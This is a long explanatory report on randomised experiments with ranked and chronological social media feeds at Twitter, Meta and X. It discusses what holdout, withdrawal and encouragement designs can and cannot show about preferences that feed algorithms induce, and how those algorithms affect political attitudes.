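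Spotify warns that as the product changes, a long-running holdout group's version eventually differs so much from everyone else's that the comparison becomes less useful. It suggests releasing the group's members and choosing a new group. This suits a company that wants to measure the combined effect of its latest features, but not a study of induced preferences, because the new group's members have already used the features being withheld. The study becomes a withdrawal design and loses the old group's years of separate history. Keeping the old group preserves that history but raises the question of whether it is fair to leave people without improvements for so long.

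### Posts written for the ranked feed

Even someone who has never had a ranked feed may read posts that people wrote with one in mind. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn what spreads from the messages that ranking rewards, which gradually changes what everyone can read. The commentary responds to mixed results from experiments on individual users. One on Facebook and Instagram found no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months, while a later one on X found that the ranked feed shifted some political opinions. Clementson argues that ranking could do serious harm through the supply of posts even if it had little short-term effect on the people reading them.

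This affects what a holdout can measure. Let Y(r, s) be the share of angry posts in a person's feed, where r is 1 if that person has a ranked feed and s is 1 if ranking has influenced what others post. The figures are invented.

| The user's feed | What other people post | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Not influenced by ranking: Y(0,0) | 15% |
| Chronological | Influenced by ranking: Y(0,1) | 22% |
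| Ranked | Influenced by ranking: Y(1,1) | 30% |

The full effect of introducing ranking is 15 points:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

A holdout measures only the first part, which is 8 points. The other 7 points affect both groups, so they cancel out in the comparison. If angry posts gave readers a taste for political fights, people in the holdout would acquire some of that taste too.

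Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that their control group read tweets shared by treated users. They expect this made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues describe two ways ranking can alter a chronological feed. People who tweet learn to write what the algorithm promotes, and users follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. Twitter's control group had no ranked timeline, so following accounts from it would not directly affect them, but they did get the company's suggestions of whom to follow.

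Statistical corrections exist for some kinds of interference. Kuriksha and Hung (2026), in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes*, consider features that two people share, such as a new version of a calling service. When a test user calls a control user, both must have the same version, so the company chooses one for them. As a result, most people get a mixture, and the difference between the groups understates the effect of giving everyone the new version. Kuriksha and Hung, who work at Meta, correct for this with

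full effect = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in average exposure

where exposure is the share of a person's connections that use the new version, weighted by how much each connection matters. For example, test users might have the new version on 95% of their connections and control users on 5%. If test users spend 9 more minutes a day on the service, the full effect is 9 ÷ 0.9, or 10 minutes. The method can accommodate holdout groups, and the company does not need to know exactly how much each connection matters.

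The correction assumes that the effect grows in proportion to exposure, that the experiment does not change who is connected to whom, and that each person responds only to their own connections. These assumptions may be reasonable for a short test of a calling feature, but they are much less so for a feed that has influenced for years whom people follow and what they write. The correction also requires differences in exposure. Both of Twitter's groups drew on the same supply of tweets, so no comparison between them can measure the effect of ranking on that supply.

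A platform could get closer by randomising whole countries or communities that have little contact with one another, and waiting long enough for people to change what they post. It could also follow the holdout's feed from year to year. But politics and the mix of users also change over those years, so a rise in angry tweets after 2016 would not by itself show that ranking was the cause.

### Asking users what they want to see

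Comparing feeds shows what ranking adds or removes, but not whether people welcome the difference. To find that out, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets on their ranked timeline, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Their answers are stated preferences, which may differ from what their clicks suggest.

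The ranked timeline had more partisan tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Its tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Participants liked the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's tests had found that ranking kept people on the platform for longer, so judging the ranking by time spent would have hidden participants' dissatisfaction with its political tweets.

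The researchers then built a third timeline from the tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A feed built on stated preferences can therefore reinforce people's political loyalties. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the result might differ with more.

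Questions about single tweets may also miss what people want from a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed should favour. They considered the overall balance of the feed, including its range of views. Someone might not want any particular tweet from a political opponent but still want to see a few such tweets each day.

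Another approach is to ask people about their values, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026). They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance. They also classified the values expressed in posts on the users' ranked "For You" feeds and in posts from accounts those users followed.

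Posts from followed accounts tended to match a person's stated values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' popular account of the study in Fast Company Middle East, reports that X was most likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

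The researchers think X amplified posts that conflicted with users' stated values because it gave heavy weight to replies. Most interactions were likes, which usually went to posts that matched the user's values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but often went to posts that the user objected to. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as strong evidence of interest, it will show the user more posts of the same kind, giving them more occasions to reply. The conflict between amplified posts and stated values was more than four times as strong for Democrats as for Republicans, which the researchers attribute to Democrats objecting more often to the posts they replied to.

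The study was observational and did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported part of its explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to anger them. He added that X had recently given this prediction 15 times more weight for posts by friends, and that this had cut posts designed to anger people by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the 2024 results no longer describe X's feed.

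People may still want to see posts that conflict with their values. For example, they may reply to opponents because they think the argument is worth having. Epstein told 404 Media that he expected many people to care about seeing a range of content, though he had no data on this. He also said that a feed matched to users' values could become an echo chamber.

Neither Milli and colleagues nor Epstein and colleagues compared people with different histories of exposure to ranked feeds. Their participants already used the platform, and years of ranking may have influenced whom they followed, what they said they wanted and even the values they reported. Twitter could have checked this by showing its two randomised groups the same tweets and asking them the same questions. A clear difference in their answers would have suggested that the years of ranking had an effect, as long as similar kinds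 of people had left each group.

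## Switching the ranked feed off on Facebook and Instagram

In autumn 2020, Meta and a group of academics took the ranked feed away from thousands of Facebook and Instagram users. Unlike Twitter's control group, these people had used ranked feeds before. This made the study a withdrawal design, and comparing them with users who kept the ranked feed largely misses any tastes both groups had already acquired from it. The same problem affects the claim by Instagram's head in September 2026 that people use the app much less, and enjoy it less, without ranking.

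### The 2020 election experiment

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned consenting users to keep the default ranked feed or get one with the newest posts first. Invitations in people's feeds brought in around 40,000 volunteers, according to a news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). Cunningham (2023), who reviewed this and two related experiments, says it ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Participants answered the survey on political attitudes after about a month and a half on average.

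People without the ranked feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, were less active there, and saw different content. The percentages in the table are shares of everything that people with the ranked feed saw.

| Content | Facebook, ranked feed | Instagram, ranked feed | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 14% | 5% | More on both |
| From untrustworthy sources | 3% | 1% | More on both |
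| Uncivil | 3% | 2% | Less on Facebook |

On Facebook, the chronological feed also showed people more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

None of this had a significant effect on people's views on political issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. For comparison, Cunningham notes that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, from around 25 to 50 on an index. If a standard deviation is about the same size in both cases, 0.03 is roughly 0.7 of a point on that index.

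Given these results, a few weeks without ranking is unlikely to change the average volunteer's political attitudes much. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the effects ranking had before the study. Years of ranking could have made some users colder towards the other party, and the comparison would show this only if the coldness faded within weeks of losing the ranked feed. The experiment also mainly measured political attitudes and knowledge, and a person's taste in posts could have changed without affecting either.

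Cunningham adds that the experiment changed individual users' feeds but not their friends' and family's, and only for a short time. Allowing for these and other differences, Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, a large part of the 40-year rise. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the rise, partly because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. The multiplier is a guess, but it shows that a small effect on individuals is poor evidence of the effect on a whole country.

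Milli and colleagues did find an effect on feelings when they asked Twitter users about individual tweets. After reading tweets the ranking algorithm had selected, people felt better about their own political side and worse about the other than they did after reading tweets from the chronological feed. The two results are compatible, because a tweet can annoy someone for a moment without changing how they feel about a party a month later. The Twitter study did not follow people long enough to see whether the annoyance lasted.

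### Meta's emergency changes

The ranked feed changed during the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, Meta began introducing 63 "break glass" changes to Facebook's news feed to make untrustworthy news about the election less visible, according to University College Dublin. More than half of the three-month experiment took place after that.

Jackson (2024) recounts in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that five social scientists raised the problem in a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment. In the letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues show that the emergency measures systematically reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. They object that Guess and colleagues drew conclusions about Facebook's algorithm without taking this into account.

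Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy sources normally make up 5% of a ranked feed and 4% of a chronological one, and that emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%. An experiment during the emergency would show that removing ranking raises exposure to these sources by 1 percentage point, but in an ordinary month removing it would lower exposure by 1 point. Both results would be correct for the feeds people had at the time, but only the second would measure the effect of ordinary ranking.

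The original researchers replied in an online letter that *Science* published with the critique. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, who followed the project as an independent observer, recalled that Facebook had publicly announced it was changing the algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed it widely.

The emergency changes did not undo the random assignment, so the experiment still compares two similar groups. But because of them, its result on untrustworthy content cannot support a general claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation. Comparing the groups' feeds before November with their feeds afterwards would be a useful check, although the weeks before an election are not typical either. Outsiders cannot easily adjust for the changes because the timing and exact effects of most of them are not public.

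The finding on attitudes may be less affected by the problem. The University of Technology Sydney commentary *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that a newer study from the same collaboration removed content from untrustworthy sources and found no measurable change in people's beliefs. This suggests that a few percentage points more or less of such content would not have changed the average participant's views much. But most users saw little of it, so an average could hide an effect on the few who saw a lot. The commentary also warns that large platforms may use the study to clear themselves of blame.

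### What Instagram's head claimed

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told journalists in Australia on 10 September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports that he spoke while the Australian government was consulting on a law to make it easier to turn ranking off.

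The news site Infobae gives the fullest account of Mosseri's evidence. He said that Instagram asks people every day how satisfied they are with the app and whether particular posts were worth their time, and that both measures drop sharply without ranking. He drew on the company's experience in other countries but gave no exact figures. The press accounts mention no published test behind the claims.

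Without one, it is hard to know what the 50% means. "As much as" suggests the largest fall in some set of results, but he did not say which set. Nor did he say how long people had been without ranking, or whether Instagram had chosen them at random. If they had chosen the chronological feed themselves, they may already have been light users.

The 2020 experiment supports the direction of his claim about time, but not the size. The news report on that experiment also described a fall of around half, but in their own summary Guess and colleagues say only that time spent fell substantially, and they don't mention satisfaction.

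Mosseri attributes the fall to the way a chronological feed favours whoever posts most. As reported in *Шефът на Инстаграм*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he argues that friends post much less than professional creators, who post much less than companies, so company posts crowd out the rest. He says people then use the app less, which leaves everyone who posts with a smaller audience.

Constantin accepts that this is a problem but blames Instagram for part of it, because the ranked feed had rewarded professional accounts for posting so often. If that is right, people who leave the ranked feed still see posts that it encouraged, as Twitter's control group probably did. If everyone switched, companies might post more to reach people, or they might stop once so many posts drove the audience away.

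Constantin also points out that many supporters of the Australian law want people to spend less time on social media, so they would count a fall in engagement as a success. This is a good response to the engagement figure but not to Meta's claim about satisfaction, which would show that users were worse off if Meta could substantiate it. Mosseri conceded that the company pays too much attention to what it can measure and too little to what it can't.

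### Real preference or adaptation

Even a well-documented fall in satisfaction could have two explanations. People may prefer ranked feeds, and would have done so even if they had never used one. Or they may have adapted to ranking, so that a chronological feed now suits them less than it otherwise would have.

Users can adapt to a ranked feed without any change in taste. Someone with a ranked feed can follow 800 accounts and forget about most of them, because the system hides the dull ones. When the ranking stops, posts from all 800 come back. Someone who had always had a chronological feed would already have unfollowed the shops that post ten times a day.

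A platform could separate users' own preferences from their adaptation to a feed by randomly giving new accounts either a ranked or a chronological feed for six months, then randomly switching half of each group to the other feed. The table shows invented average satisfaction scores out of 10.

| Feed for the first six months | Satisfaction with a ranked feed now | Satisfaction with a chronological feed now | Advantage of ranking |
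|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Chronological | 6.8 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

A withdrawal experiment covers only the first row, where people lose 2.0 points of satisfaction without ranking. People who have never had a ranked feed gain only 0.6 points from getting one, so the other 1.4 points depend on having used ranking before. If the advantage had been 2.0 points in both rows, past use would explain none of it.

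The 0.6 in the second row may be too low, because a ranking system has little information about people whose clicks all come from a chronological feed, and its first rankings for them may be poor. The platform could give the system a few weeks to learn, but the users would start adapting during those weeks. An experiment on X did switch people in both directions and found that the effects of turning ranking on and off were not equal and opposite.

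Other measurements could show what kind of adaptation is involved. The platform could give a random half of the people who have lost ranking a quick way to mute accounts that post too often. If only that half's satisfaction recovers, the cluttered list of accounts was the problem. If both halves recover equally over a few weeks, the initial drop was probably irritation at the change or a habit they had to break. The platform would also have to account for people who had left. To test for a change in taste, it would need ratings of the same posts from people with different histories.

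### What people say they want

The YouGov poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer a chronological feed and 26% prefer an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% prefer a chronological feed and 44% prefer an algorithmic one.

YouGov had earlier asked Americans about each kind of feed separately, and 76% called chronological display a good idea while 48% said the same of algorithmic display. These figures total 124%, so at least 24% approved of both. Many people who choose "chronological" when they have to pick one may therefore not object to ranking, and might be happy to switch between the two.

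Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other platforms have often said that users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage less with them. The platforms treat engagement as the better guide, but people can spend longer on a feed they would rather not have, as the angry replies on X suggest. Poll answers are also flawed, since respondents may be imagining a tidy feed of friends' posts that no platform now offers.

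The YouGov poll cannot show whether heavy use leads people to like algorithmic feeds, although the heaviest users' answers look like a sign of adaptation. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which apparently covers the same poll, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. That may be true, but people who already like algorithmic feeds have more reason to use social media heavily, which would produce the same pattern. Sky TG24 also reports that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, so heavy users may prefer algorithms partly because they are younger. Only an experiment that changed how much people used ranked feeds could show whether using them led people to like them.

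Instagram offers a chronological feed of followed accounts in a menu that opens from the logo. Mosseri's educated guess is that a low single-digit percentage of Australians use it. He has said that only a very vocal minority want chronological feeds back, but he also attributed the low use to people not knowing about the option, and agreed that Instagram could make it easier to find. If most people don't know about the option, its low use is weak evidence of how many would want it. In Australia, the app returns to the ranked feed each time someone closes and reopens it, so anyone who prefers the chronological feed has to keep choosing it.

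### Randomly prompting people to opt out

People who opt out of the ranked feed are probably a poor comparison group, because they differ from other users in ways that are likely to affect the result. They know about the setting and care enough to use it, and many may already have been trying to cut down on their use of the platforms.

A company can deal with this by randomising a prompt instead of the feed. It shows a random group a message offering the chronological feed and leaves the choice to them. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. The prompt raises the share of people who opt out, but otherwise the two groups are alike on average. The effect of the feed on people who switch because of the prompt is

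effect = (average outcome if prompted − average outcome if not prompted) ÷ (share opting out if prompted − share opting out if not prompted)

Suppose that an app has three kinds of user. The company cannot tell them apart in advance, and the figures are invented.

| Kind of user | Share of users | Minutes a day with ranking | Minutes a day without ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opts out with or without a prompt | 3% | 30 | 25 |
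| Opts out only if prompted | 20% | 40 | 30 |
| Never opts out | 77% | 55 | Unknown |

In the unprompted group, 3% opt out and average use is 0.03 × 25 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.77 × 55 = 51.1 minutes. In the prompted group, 23% opt out and average use is 0.03 × 25 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.77 × 55 = 49.1 minutes. The difference of −2 minutes is the intention-to-treat effect of the prompt. The prompt led only a fifth of users to change their feed, so the effect on each of them is −2 ÷ 0.20 = −10 minutes, which matches the table.

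In the unprompted group, people who opted out average 25 minutes and those who didn't average about 52. Losing the ranked feed cuts use by 5 minutes among those who opted out. The other 22 minutes of the gap existed before they changed the setting, so simply comparing them with those who didn't opt out would suggest a cut of 27 minutes, or about half.

The formula is valid only if the prompt affects people's use solely by getting them to change feeds. A message about ranking might also make people think about how much time they spend on the app and cut down without switching. To guard against this, the company could show the other group a message of the same length about an unrelated setting. The formula also requires that the prompt does not lead anyone who would otherwise have opted out to keep the ranked feed, and that one person's choice does not affect another's use. The last condition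 would fail if enough people switched that their friends noticed they were getting fewer replies to their posts.

The result applies to the 20% whom the prompt persuaded. It doesn't directly measure the effect on the 77%, who might lose far more than 10 minutes if someone took the ranked feed away. An experiment that assigns feeds, as the 2020 one did, includes such people if they volunteer. The encouragement design measures the effect on the people whose choice a law requiring prompts would change.

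It also needs many more participants. Dividing by 0.20 makes the margin of error five times as large, so the company needs about 25 times as many people as it would if everyone accepted their assigned feed. If the prompt raised opting out by only 2 percentage points, the company would need about 2,500 times as many. Instagram has enough users for this, but few academic studies have enough participants.

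Most people who respond to a prompt have used ranked feeds for years, so the 10 minutes could reflect either preference or adaptation. The same random prompt can help separate the two if the company waits six months and then shows everyone the same set of posts. The formula would then give how much six months without ranking changes people's ratings of those posts. Prompting people at sign-up would be even better, because those who accepted would have no history with that app's ranked feed.

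### Opt-out laws as a source of comparisons

Australia's proposal could create prompts nationwide. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 8 September 2026 that platforms would have to let users choose between recommended content and a chronological feed of accounts they follow. The plan, which HuffPost Greece's *Instagram* calls "My Feed, My Way", is part of a proposed Digital Duty of Care, with fines of up to 100 million dollars. It was still under consultation when Mosseri spoke two days later.

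Reports differ on how the choice would work. Constantin describes a prompt to turn ranking off, while Hutchinson describes ranking as something users would have to opt into. The difference considerably affects what researchers could learn, because a prompt moves people who want to switch to a chronological feed, while a chronological default also moves people who never change a setting.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (predicting a person's interests from their data). The rule took effect in all member countries at the same time, so it left no untreated group within the EU, and users choose the option themselves rather than being randomly assigned to it.

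In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. Infobae's account suggests that in September 2026 Instagram's chronological setting still reset itself in Australia but not in the Netherlands. Researchers could compare how Dutch users' behaviour changed after the ruling with how behaviour changed in a neighbouring country over the same months.

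That comparison would probably be too crude. If the share of Dutch users with a chronological feed rose from 2% to 4%, and each of them spent 10 minutes less a day on the app, the national average would fall by only 0.2 minutes. A football tournament or a spell of good weather could easily move the average by more. Publicity about the court case might also have changed how people used Instagram, regardless of which feed they had.

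Australia could get a better comparison with little extra effort by introducing its prompts in stages. If users were randomly assigned to see the prompt in either the first month or the seventh, the later group would serve as an unprompted comparison for six months. Researchers could then survey both groups about the same posts, if the law also gave them access to the platforms' data.

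## Switching the ranked feed on at X

In summer 2023, four academics randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as off. Their paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), reports that turning it on moved users' political opinions to the right, while turning it off did not move opinions back.

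### Two experiments in one

X offered two tabs at the time. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. "For you", the default, ranked posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow, so switching to it changed which posts appeared as well as their order. Anyone could choose either tab, which allowed the researchers to run the experiment without X's help. Through YouGov, they recruited people who used X at least several times a month and offered them $2.50 to keep to an assigned tab and return for a second survey. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

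Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers gave everyone an equal chance of being assigned either feed, whatever they had used before, and this produced four groups. If Y(before, now) is a group's average answer in the second survey,

effect of switching on = Y(chronological, ranked) − Y(chronological, chronological)

effect of switching off = Y(ranked, chronological) − Y(ranked, ranked)

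Each line compares people who had used the same feed before being randomly assigned to different groups, so each is a separate experiment. The second is a withdrawal design, like the Meta election experiment.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Switched off | Stayed ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 626 | 580 | 1,841 | 1,918 |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 78.9% | 80.5% |
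| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |

On all three political questions, the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from the other three groups, whose answers were similar. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed answered much like people who had used it all along. We would expect this if ranking shifts opinions fairly quickly and the shift lasts. But only comparisons between groups that started on the same feed are randomised, so the similarity between groups that started on different feeds could be a coincidence.

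### Do the two effects differ?

Switching the ranked feed on raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share of users calling the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and the share without a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Switching the feed off had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures.

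Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indices and adjusted for participants' pre-experiment characteristics. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. For political outcomes, positive values are shifts in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Index | Switching on | Switching off | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.21) |
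| Policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.25) |
| Trump investigations | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| War in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.05) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
| All policy and news attitudes | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.06) | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.04) |

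An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both, so the two need a direct comparison. If switching off undid switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. The sums in the last column, most of the intervals for switching off and those for partisanship were calculated for this report from Gauthier and colleagues' published estimates and P values (a P value is the chance of a result at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero).

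For the index of all attitudes, the effect of switching on is 0.124 with a P value of 0.004, which implies a standard error of about 0.043. The effect of switching off is 0.017 with a P value of 0.453, which implies about 0.023. The two effects come from different people, so

standard error of the sum = √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The sum is 0.141, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.24. The two effects therefore differ reliably, so switching off did not reverse what switching on did to people's attitudes. The same holds for policy priorities and the war in Ukraine.

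The evidence on the Trump investigations is borderline. The effect of switching off rounds to zero, so its standard error can't be recovered from the P value. The table assumes that this standard error is about half the one for switching on, as it is for most of the other measures. In the unadjusted percentages, the two effects add up to 4.5 points, with an interval from about −0.9 to 9.9. Engagement shows no reliable difference, so switching off may well undo the extra use of X.

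The comparison for switching the ranked feed off had three times as many people as the one for switching it on, so a lack of data does not explain why switching off showed no effect. Because of this imbalance, ignoring which feed people had used before would have hidden the result. Comparing everyone assigned to the ranked feed with everyone assigned to the chronological one would have given an effect of roughly 0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017, or 0.02 standard deviations.

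### Follows as a lasting trace

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises partly because people follow accounts the ranked feed shows them and keep following those accounts after they leave it. To see what each feed contained, they asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts on each tab. A language model labelled the posts, and the researchers checked its labels against human judgements.

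| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| By conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| By liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| By news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones on both tabs, but ranking increased the conservative share more than the liberal share. It also cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half.

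People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Switching the ranked feed off changed none of these measures significantly, so people who left it kept following the accounts they had followed while using it.

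To isolate the effect of these follows, Gauthier and colleagues compared what the two groups saw, or would have seen, on the chronological tab. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the group that had switched the ranked feed on, an increase of 60%. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher (1.0 to 11.3). No such gap existed before the experiment. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) raises the problem that activity on one of X's tabs may update the data X uses to personalise the other. The chronological tab avoids this problem because it contains only posts from followed accounts, so a difference there should come from whom people follow.

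In an interview published as T-invariant's *Social Networks*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, calls this a ratchet effect. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows the accounts it promoted. They still follow those accounts after switching it off, so they keep reading much of the same political content and have little reason to change their mind. This could also explain why the Meta experiment found no change in attitudes.

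The explanation came after the result. Philine Widmer, another of the researchers, told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that they had not expected the effects to be so one-directional. The experiment also did not randomise which accounts users followed, so it cannot show how much of the shift in opinion those follows caused.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody in the experiment switched the ranked feed on and then off again. People who had switched it on were still supposed to be using it when they answered the second survey, so the 0.12 may include a passing reaction to that week's posts. Nature Asia nevertheless describes the effects as lasting after the ranked feed is switched off. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes the asymmetry to the accounts people followed, while the paper claims only that these follows help to explain it.

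Keeping both of the originally chronological groups on the chronological feed for another month, then comparing them, would have tested whether the effects last. A browser extension could also have hidden the newly followed accounts from a random half of the users who had switched to the ranked feed. If that half's opinions had then drifted back and the other half's had not, this would have shown that the new follows were sustaining the change.

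### Whose choice is a follow?

The ranked feed caused the extra follows, but they show a preference the algorithm induced only if users would not otherwise have wanted those accounts' posts.

There is a fair case that the preference was the user's own. People follow accounts deliberately and can unfollow them at any time. Gauthier and colleagues themselves attribute changes in follows to users' preferences and behaviour. The ranked feed also showed people more posts by liberal activists, with an increase about as large as for conservative activists, but people did not follow more liberal activists as a result, so exposure alone was evidently not enough. Zhuravskaya takes this as an indirect sign that conservative posts were more engaging.

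The shift in opinion also appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably. People who already leaned that way may have discovered commentators they would always have liked, rather than changed their tastes.

But the contrast between liberal and conservative activists is weaker evidence than it looks. These users' chronological feeds already had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so the users may already have followed most of the liberal activists they liked and had fewer left to discover.

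The case that the feed induced the preference starts with the change in users' opinions. People can find a commentator they like without changing their views on Ukraine over seven weeks. If reading those posts changed what users believed, it may also have changed which accounts they wanted to read next. The ranked feed also showed far fewer posts from news organisations, so users had less chance of finding a newspaper they would have liked. Following an account takes one tap, and users may keep following it only because they haven't noticed that they no longer want it.

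Discovery probably explains much of the new following. The change in opinions is harder to explain that way, although new information can change someone's mind without changing their values. Researchers could test whether discovery explains the follows by showing people who stayed on the chronological feed recent posts from accounts that similar users followed after switching to the ranked feed. If they followed those accounts just as readily, discovery would be the more likely explanation.

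### People who had chosen the chronological feed

The ranked feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. Randomisation still gives a valid estimate of the effect of switching the ranked feed on for people like them. But switching on and switching off were tested on different kinds of user, so a difference between the two effects could reflect who the users were rather than what they had seen before.

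Users who started on the chronological feed were slightly older on average than those who started on the ranked feed (51.6 years against 50.1). More of them had a college degree (63% against 56%), and more used X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the results held. They also used the characteristics to predict which feed each person started with. If these characteristics explained the asymmetry, the effects should have varied with the predicted feed, but they varied only with the actual starting feed.

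The second check is less convincing than it sounds, because the measured differences between the groups are so small that a prediction based on them would hardly separate the groups. Neither check covers unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of people who like to be in control, who might choose a chronological feed and also react differently to losing it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Twitter's long-running holdout would have avoided this problem because Twitter chose its members at random.

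Many chronological users had probably also seen the ranked feed before leaving it. Gauthier and colleagues write of "initial exposure" to the algorithm, but for these people the experiment measured the effect of returning to it. If even a short time with ranking had a lasting effect, some of them would already have been affected when the experiment began. Their earlier exposure may have been too brief to have that effect, or may have come before Elon Musk bought the company and the feed changed. In any case, the estimate may not apply to someone opening X for the first time. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, makes a similar point in the same collection of reactions.

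### Compliance and missing data

The researchers relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The extension recorded the actual setting, and 89% of those who ran it were using the assigned feed, but people willing to install it were probably more conscientious than the rest.

When people ignore their assigned setting, the measured effects shrink. This could not by itself create an effect of switching on, but it could help to hide an effect of switching off if people drifted back to the default tab. The drift would have to have been large. If half of those who had switched off were really using the ranked feed, and a full switch would have had an effect of −0.12, the measured effect would be about −0.06, still outside the interval of −0.03 to 0.06. The results were also similar among people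 whose setting the extension had confirmed.

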